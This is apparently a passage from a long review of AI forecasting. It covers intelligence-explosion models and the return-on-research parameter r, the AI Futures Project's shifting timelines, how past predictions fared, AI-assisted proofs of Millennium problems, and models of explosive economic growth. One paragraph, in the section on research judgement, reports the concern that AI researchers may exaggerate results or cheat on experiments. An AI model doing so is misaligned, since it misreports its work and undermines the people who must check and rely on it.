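If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take only about 27 months in total, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last, but efficiency still grows about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in just over six years.

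### Why the formula fails before the end

Efficiency has a ceiling because no program can do useful work without computation, but practical delays would matter long before progress reached it. Eth and Davidson (2025) note in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that training an AI system from scratch takes months. By the tenth doubling in the example where r is 1.2, researchers would need a new model about every month to benefit from their discoveries.

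The value of r can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect bottlenecks to weaken the feedback at some point, which would make the acceleration temporary. Even if it stopped after ten doublings, it would have made the same chips a thousand times as productive in 19 months.

### Estimates of r

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws on studies finding that, for several kinds of software, doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance or efficiency. It estimates a roughly even chance that AI-driven software research would accelerate.

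*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate for AI itself. Its central value for the return on efficiency, which corresponds to r, is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If the first doubling again takes three months, the simple formula gives a runaway after more than five and a half years at 1.07 and after nine months at 2.52. At 0.45, each doubling takes more than twice as long as the last. The data therefore fit both a runaway within a year and a rapid slowdown.

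Tadepalli thinks a high r is not enough. The simple formula treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one. He finds that implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, AI must both become more efficient and become able to do a growing share of research tasks. The slower of these improvements determines the long-run pace.

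The second condition comes from a ceiling on research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and does them in unlimited quantities, people still have to do the rest:

maximum research = research by people alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research about sixfold, and AI that can do 90% about 370-fold. If σ were zero, meaning every project needed its tasks in fixed proportions, AI that can do half the tasks could only double research.

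Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast α is growing and gets a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of his simulations, and both returns are high enough for an explosion in 49%. That share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects how little outsiders know about that rate.

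### Davidson's takeoff models

In 2023, Tom Davidson, who devised the "semi-informative priors" method, built on Cotra's biological anchors with a model in which AI does a growing share of AI research as it improves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, his central result is that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and will become significantly superhuman within another year. AI counts as able to do a job if it is capable enough in principle, even if nobody has yet adapted it to the job or given it a robot body.

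Forecasters call this a "slow" takeoff because AI begins to help early and progress accelerates gradually. The name is misleading because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a gradual takeoff is further ahead at every stage than a sudden one. In a sudden takeoff, AI contributes almost nothing until some breakthrough, so progress before then is slower.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a narrower case, which begins when AI can do all AI research and needs no additional chips. Four inputs determine the result:

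- the initial jump in the speed of software progress
- r
- the distance to the limits of software efficiency
- the loss from running many AI researchers in parallel, since a thousand copies will sometimes duplicate each other's work

Unlike the 2023 model, this one leaves out hardware research, increased spending on computing and the long period in which AI does only part of the work. It therefore models how fast an intelligence explosion would go once it began. Estimating when superintelligence will arrive also requires a forecast of when AI will take over research.

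A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that its formal presentation could make crude guesses look like evidence. Tadepalli's wide interval for the return on efficiency supports that criticism. The model is still useful for working out what a set of guesses implies and which guess affects the result most.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's model has AI automate coding first, then research taste, and finally the whole research process. A reader of the newsletter Interconnects summarises the reasoning in *AI 2027* about the step from automating coding to automating the rest of AI research. Once AI can do all the coding, this step might take unassisted people about five more years. AI would speed up their work. If it made research five times as fast on average, for example, the step would take one year.

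To date the automated coder, the model originally relied on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In its simplest form, the extra speed grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The extra speed would then have to rise from 1 to 19:

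log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The full model allows for AI speeding up its own development, among other things.

The growth rate comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. Taken literally, these answers imply that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo allowed for an unusually strong model at the end of the period and deferred partly to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff may exaggerate, which wouldn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerated the extra speed by the same factor, but would make it too short if they exaggerated more with each new model.

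A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its team may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

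The August version also simulates the training needed to apply a new algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The authors then adjusted its output using their own judgement. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes. Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

### How the authors' medians moved

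For the April 2025 row below, Kokotajlo's median comes from Astral Codex Ten and Lifland's from his own later account.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Intelligence explosion for Kokotajlo, superhuman coder for Lifland | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
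| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The medians moved later during 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project cited METR's faster trend and the commercial success of coding agents. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

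The last change is larger than it looks, because the milestone became harder. In November, all the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in the same year that only Kokotajlo, in August, had expected even an automated coder. thezvi reports that Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Until then, the authors had continued to disagree despite sharing evidence and software. In August, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that their predictions had not converged even though Kokotajlo's milestones were getting close. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning".

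### The 1.7-fold speed-up

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues conclude from it that AI is making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. METR's own figures, 1.9 times the earlier rate with about 80% of the increase due to AI, give the same result:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Staff also have to wait for training runs, so their own productivity would have to rise much more to achieve this. In the earlier example of a 20-day experiment with 9 days of waiting, they would have to work about four times as fast.

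Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Either the model was wrong or METR's estimate is too high. At the low end of METR's range, the AI-caused speed-up is only about 1.2 times, and there is little case for a drastic change. Someone who had trusted the August model should therefore have ended up between its prediction and METR's figure. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no firm conclusion.

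Their dates for the superhuman AI researcher vary with the method.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
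| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if a software-only explosion happens | During 2027 |
| Extending staff's self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the predicted date later, because the simulations that fitted both figures had slower growth.

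The methods are also not independent, because most of them use METR's assessment or Anthropic's own data. An error in either would move several dates together. Most of the simple extrapolations also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late.

Lifland and colleagues put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. This estimate, like the dates in the table, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecast is early even by the standards of people who worry about AI takeover. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of the AI safety community still expects the most extreme risks to be a few years away.

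### Scarce computing power for experiments

AI could do the work of millions of researchers, but they would have to share the chips needed to test their ideas, which could limit how much they speed up AI progress. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu explain that this objection depends on whether research labour and computing power are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other.

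Let L be the amount of thinking and K the computing power for experiments, with both starting at 1. If they are strong complements, research output might be:

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

Ten times as much thinking then gives 1.8 times as much research, and no amount of thinking can more than double it. If better thinking can partly replace experiments, output might instead be √(L × K). Ten times as much thinking would then give 3.2 times as much research, and a thousand times as much thinking would give 32 times as much.

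Davidson and Eth reply that K can grow even if the number of chips stays fixed. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. If every doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments per chip, L and K grow together and the ceiling rises.

The reply assumes that experiments that use little computing power remain informative. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers may have to test them at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in computing power. Nobody has observed what happens to algorithmic progress when the supply of chips stops growing for years. Tadepalli leaves the chips needed for experiments and training out of his model, so his 49% does not account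 for this objection.

### Research judgement

AI may write code and run experiments well but choose poor questions. Cunningham and colleagues list this lack of taste among the reasons human labour could remain a bottleneck, and much of the AI Futures Project's November forecast depends on how quickly AI acquires taste.

There is some evidence that AI is acquiring research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth asking. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" for research taste. P-Zero had not published the results, and it used tasks with verifiable answers. In real research it can take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, so developers have fewer good examples for training that judgement.

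Halstead also suggests that "epistemics and alignment" may hold AI back. If an AI doing research exaggerates its results or cheats on experiments, people have to check its work, however skilled it is. He notes that these problems already reduce the measured speed-up, so a simple extrapolation partly accounts for them. They would cause a new slowdown only if reliability improved more slowly than technical skill.

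### Harder ideas and limited resources

Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. For example, AI developers have already removed duplicate text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, so they cannot make those gains again. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

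In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a singularity requires general intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that this is unlikely because new ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow progress, and physical resources are limited. He also doubts that exponential growth in hardware or software brings exponential growth in intelligence, since in many fields large increases in computing power have brought only modest improvements in performance.

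These are good reasons to doubt an explosion that continues through dozens of doublings. They are weaker objections to the forecasts for 2027, which require AI to overtake human researchers but not to keep accelerating for long afterwards. The formula also already includes the growing difficulty of ideas, which lowers r. To rule out even a short explosion, a sceptic has to show that r is below 1 for AI research or that some other bottleneck applies soon.

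### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without additional people or chips. They add up the ways in which better algorithms affect the discovery of further ones:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, and a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% rise in capability then speeds up discovery by 1%, the total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 1) = 0.8, and growth slows. If AI takes on more of the research and the same rise in capability speeds up discovery by 1.5%, the total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 1.5) = 1.05, and growth accelerates. A fairly small change in how much AI contributes can therefore turn slowing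 growth into accelerating growth.

By their rough calibration, each additional ECI point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to meet the threshold. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, productivity would grow 3.3-fold annually with gains of 9% per point, and 7-fold with gains of 15%. If engineers overstate their gains, the true figure is even further below the threshold.

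METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is consistent with this, because AI can make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. If r is 0.8, for example, suddenly doubling research effort would halve the time to the next improvement, but each later improvement would again take longer than the last.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI becomes much better at optimising algorithms but not at most other valuable work. In that case, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive long before top-expert-dominating AI.

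The September estimate predates METR's assessment of Anthropic by seven weeks, and Cunningham and colleagues already thought the return per ECI point was rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. One of the November forecasts reaches a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 by extending the same kind of rise in a straight line. To test that extrapolation, outsiders would need AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

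## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2027 yet, but researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. The early predictions were far too optimistic. Since 2022, forecasters have more often underestimated progress, at least on tests.

### Predictions from the 1950s to the 1970s

Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that people do.

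Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

Programs of the time could already prove theorems in logic and solve calculus problems. People find these hard, so it seemed natural that machines would soon manage what people find easy. But recognising a face or crossing a cluttered room turned out to be much harder for a computer than calculus.

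In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, taken from a collection of public statements going back to 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year, which was most often 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts contradicted one another, and that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed.

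Katja Grace found in 2016 that the comparison with non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how a person argued for a date, not whether the person was an expert, and they accepted the correction. The error does not affect their finding that forecasts cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, but people who think AI is centuries away seldom announce a date, which weakens that finding.

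Until human-level AI exists, every prediction of its arrival whose date has passed will have been wrong. A list compiled in 2012 could therefore contain only failed predictions and ones whose dates had not yet passed, whether AI was 15 years away or 150. The list is good evidence that confident experts can be wrong by decades, but it helps little in estimating how far away human-level AI still is.

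### Forecasts made since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the participants in its 2022 tournament on 38 short-range questions that resolved by mid-2025. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI and climate change. The institute's paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

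Todd's October 2026 review found that superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did. This is compatible with FRI's finding that the two groups were equally accurate overall, because FRI's scores cover several subjects and Todd's cover only AI. Todd also puts the public among the groups that expected the slowest progress.

A third group did better at forecasting test results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest about the state of AI at the end of 2025. The table combines their forecasts with those in Todd's review. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of problems from programming contests.

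| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (AI Digest respondents) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest respondents) | $30.4 billion |
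| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast fell further short than his did. He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can climb. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 32% in two years. A forecaster who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and assumes it will keep gaining two points every six months will predict only 10%.

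The AI Digest respondents did not generally underestimate AI progress. Besides FrontierMath, they were almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning research, and they overestimated the result on a well-known programming test, forecasting 88% when it was 80.9%. Their only large error on a test was in cybersecurity, where they forecast 62% and AI reached 82%. But they were an unusual group, as most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

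Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that AI companies achieved. This was partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had tripled that figure, the fastest growth many of them had in mind, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome.

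### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd finds that company leaders were the main group to expect advances too soon, though only slightly. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger gives a harsher assessment in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents might join the workforce that year. The site also counts Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months as a miss, although listeners disagreed about whether he meant all code or only code at companies like his.

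The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The site marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. That number is a fair test of his career advice, but it does not directly test whether AI reads scans better. The one hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard that year with 35 points out of 42.

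The success rate of one in five is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because the site selects the most prominent predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts. It also gives the same grade to a prediction that comes true a year late as to one that never comes true. Todd's rule allows for lateness, which is a large part of why he judges the same people more favourably.

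The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to grade because it contains many numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had described, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%. The result depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. In the February grading, the median over individual predictions was 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse guide than an average over categories.

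In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. These dates come from dividing the months between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and each event by 0.65. Dividing by 0.75 gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates later, before accounting for any help from AI itself. However, *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

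### Mathematics

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a major open problem was about 2054, according to Todd. The usual examples are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which mathematicians had solved. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each since 2000.

Someone with that median who thought the chance was the same every year would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026:

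1 − 0.5^(1.75/30) ≈ 0.04

Other groups expected it sooner. Murphy and colleagues report that the median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about AI, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who, in July 2025, foresaw the coming advances. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

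People had good reason for doubt at the time. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found overlooked solutions on the internet. Ten days later, the company Harmonic announced a proof of another Erdős problem. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains that this proof was genuine but settled the easier of two versions of the problem, which was about as hard as a mathematics competition question. The first somewhat famous problem solved by a language model was Erdős's unit distance conjecture, in May 2026.

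#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that the flow can break down. Its example is a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up, while its total energy stays finite. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the solution in 88 hours.

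The agents took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks later mathematicians still believed the result was correct but had learned little from the 166-page manuscript. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize, and Todd expects formal acceptance to take years.

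How much credit the AI deserves is in dispute. Mathematicians were already close to a solution, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution on 20 November.

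#### The Riemann hypothesis

In early October OpenAI released hundreds of further results at once. NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reports findings on 377 problems, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports 706 significant results. One was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where a certain function equals zero, and so about how prime numbers are distributed.

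Forecasters knew about these results but did not expect a proof of the full hypothesis so soon. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge published his proof on 20 November. One miss at 10% proves little, but forecasters had already had a large surprise in the same direction.

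Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude increasingly supplied the mathematics, some of it beyond his expertise. They produced about 17 million lines of Lean. A Lean proof can still fail to establish the intended result if the checking program has a bug, the code relies on an unproved assumption, or the formal statement differs from the original problem.

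The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, tested for all of these. They ran several independent checkers, confirmed that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and found no extra assumptions. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they certified the proof on 21 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished his own checks by 27 November.

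An error in the proof is therefore very unlikely, but mathematicians must still accept and understand it. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, and in December it had not decided how its rules apply to work done with AI. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said nobody yet fully understands the proof. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi.

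These results arrived nearly thirty years before the survey's median date and nearly sixty years after Simon's deadline for an important new theorem. Other forecasts about the same achievement remain open. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), from 17 forecasters, was December 2035. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge's guidance probably rules out the Riemann proof, and the Navier–Stokes proof would at least need to be published in such a journal.

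### How far the errors carry over

Yudkowsky regards the Riemann proof as a warning about AI in general. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, on thezvi, he argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Understanding AI says this is possible, but that the kind of intelligence needed may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so an AI that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

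Simon and Minsky also saw computers succeed at formal problems and wrongly expected success at other problems to follow, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Today's systems can do a much wider range of tasks than theirs could, so the comparison is inexact. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a program can check a proof and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

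Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and none have appeared. AI revenue has grown fast, but even if all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's $100 billion came from American customers, it would equal only about 0.3% of a $30 trillion economy. The accuracy of these forecasts is weak evidence about 2035, because someone who expects AGI in 2030 could also have predicted small effects by 2026.

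Test scores have a similar limitation. When Epoch AI divided the AI Digest respondents by when they expected HLMI, those who said 2030 or earlier had forecast higher scores than those who said later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. People can also agree about test scores and disagree about what they imply. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is, while Eli Lifland gives them more weight.

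Forecasters who underestimated progress on tests should therefore expect faster progress on the next tests and on other work that a program can check. How much earlier they should expect HLMI depends on how much of the remaining work a program can check, and the forecasts scored so far barely address that question. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's effects outside tests, partly because forecasters had so little to extrapolate from.

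## Economic growth, market prices and the view of AI as an ordinary technology

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Economists disagree much more about the next few decades. Some of their models imply growth ten times faster than today's, while others imply a gain that would be hard to find in the statistics. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much human work machines will take over and what happens to the work that remains.

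### When output can buy workers

World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100, which he calls explosive growth. At that rate, output would double in less than three years. Cotra used the same tenfold acceleration to define transformative AI.

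World economic growth has sped up a great deal over the last 10,000 years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady pace for the last 150. That steady pace makes the idea that AI could greatly speed up growth seem far-fetched. Davidson explains both facts with one feedback loop. For most of history, a larger harvest fed more people, who made more tools and thought of more improvements, which made the next harvest larger still. Then people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Higher output still paid for machines and research, but it no longer produced more workers, and growth stopped speeding up. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because companies can always use their money to buy more computers.

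Suppose machines do all the work and the economy spends part of its output on building more of them:

growth rate = share reinvested × (yearly output per machine worker ÷ its cost) − share that wears out each year

If a machine worker costs $100,000 including its building and power supply, produces $80,000 a year and lasts about five years, an economy that reinvests half its output grows by 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 20% a year. At $50,000 each, it grows by 60% a year. At $200,000, it can only replace the machines that wear out, so it doesn't grow. These prices are invented, but the example shows that explosive growth depends on what the machines cost as well as on what they can do. Today human labour limits this process, because when a firm keeps buying computers for the same staff, each extra computer adds less.

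If some of the output also pays for research that makes the machines cheaper or better, the growth rate keeps rising. Economists call the underlying condition increasing returns, which means that doubling the workers, machines and ideas more than doubles output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the case for it in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They find it plausible that AI able to replace human labour broadly would make growth about ten times faster, but they caution against high confidence because regulation or shortages of physical inputs could limit growth. Erdil thinks AI could have this effect even though he expects AGI to take decades.

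Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) turns the argument into a simulation with three connected parts. The first estimates how capable AI becomes as developers use more computing power and better algorithms. The second converts that capability into the share of tasks AI can do. The third models an economy in which investors decide how much output to spend on more computing power, and in which building very quickly costs extra. The extra cost matters because an economy cannot quickly turn half its output into chip factories, however profitable they would be. Users can change the assumptions, so GATE can show what a set of beliefs implies, but it does not provide independent evidence for those beliefs.

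### Tasks that machines cannot do

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known objection to explosive growth. Their point is that when an economy needs many different tasks, the ones that improve slowly hold back the total. How much they do so depends on how easily one task can substitute for another, the σ in Tadepalli's model of AI research. If this elasticity is 0.5, tasks are hard to substitute, and output is:

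output = 1 / (a/x + b/z)

Here *a* is the share of tasks that machines do and *x* is the amount of each, while *b* and *z* are the same quantities for people. Output, *x* and *z* all start at 1. If machines do 90% of tasks and do ten times as much of each, output rises 5.3 times. If they do a hundred times as much, it rises 9.2 times. If those tasks become free and unlimited, output still rises only to 1/0.1, or ten times its starting level.

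The tenfold limit assumes that people do no more of the remaining work than before. If everyone whose old tasks had disappeared moved to the remaining 10% of tasks, each of those tasks would get ten times as much human work, and the limit would rise to a hundredfold.

| Share of tasks that become free | Limit if human work on the rest stays the same | Limit if everyone moves to the rest |
|---|---|---|
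| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | None | None |

The truth would probably lie between the two columns, because most accountants cannot become surgeons. Even under the stricter limit for 90%, a tenfold rise in output, an economy could grow explosively at 30% a year for nearly nine years. The bottleneck argument is much stronger against growth that continues for generations, or if automation stops at half of all tasks.

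In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fit a model of this kind to American history. They find that, task by task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving workers to quickly improving machines. In a presentation of the work, they state an important assumption, that the tasks people automate next tend to be those with the highest labour costs.

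Software shows how weak links work in Jones and Tonetti's model. It accounts for about 2% of GDP, so an unlimited supply would make the country only about 2% richer. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. But the results vary widely with the assumptions. In the fastest scenario, where machines in every field improve as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

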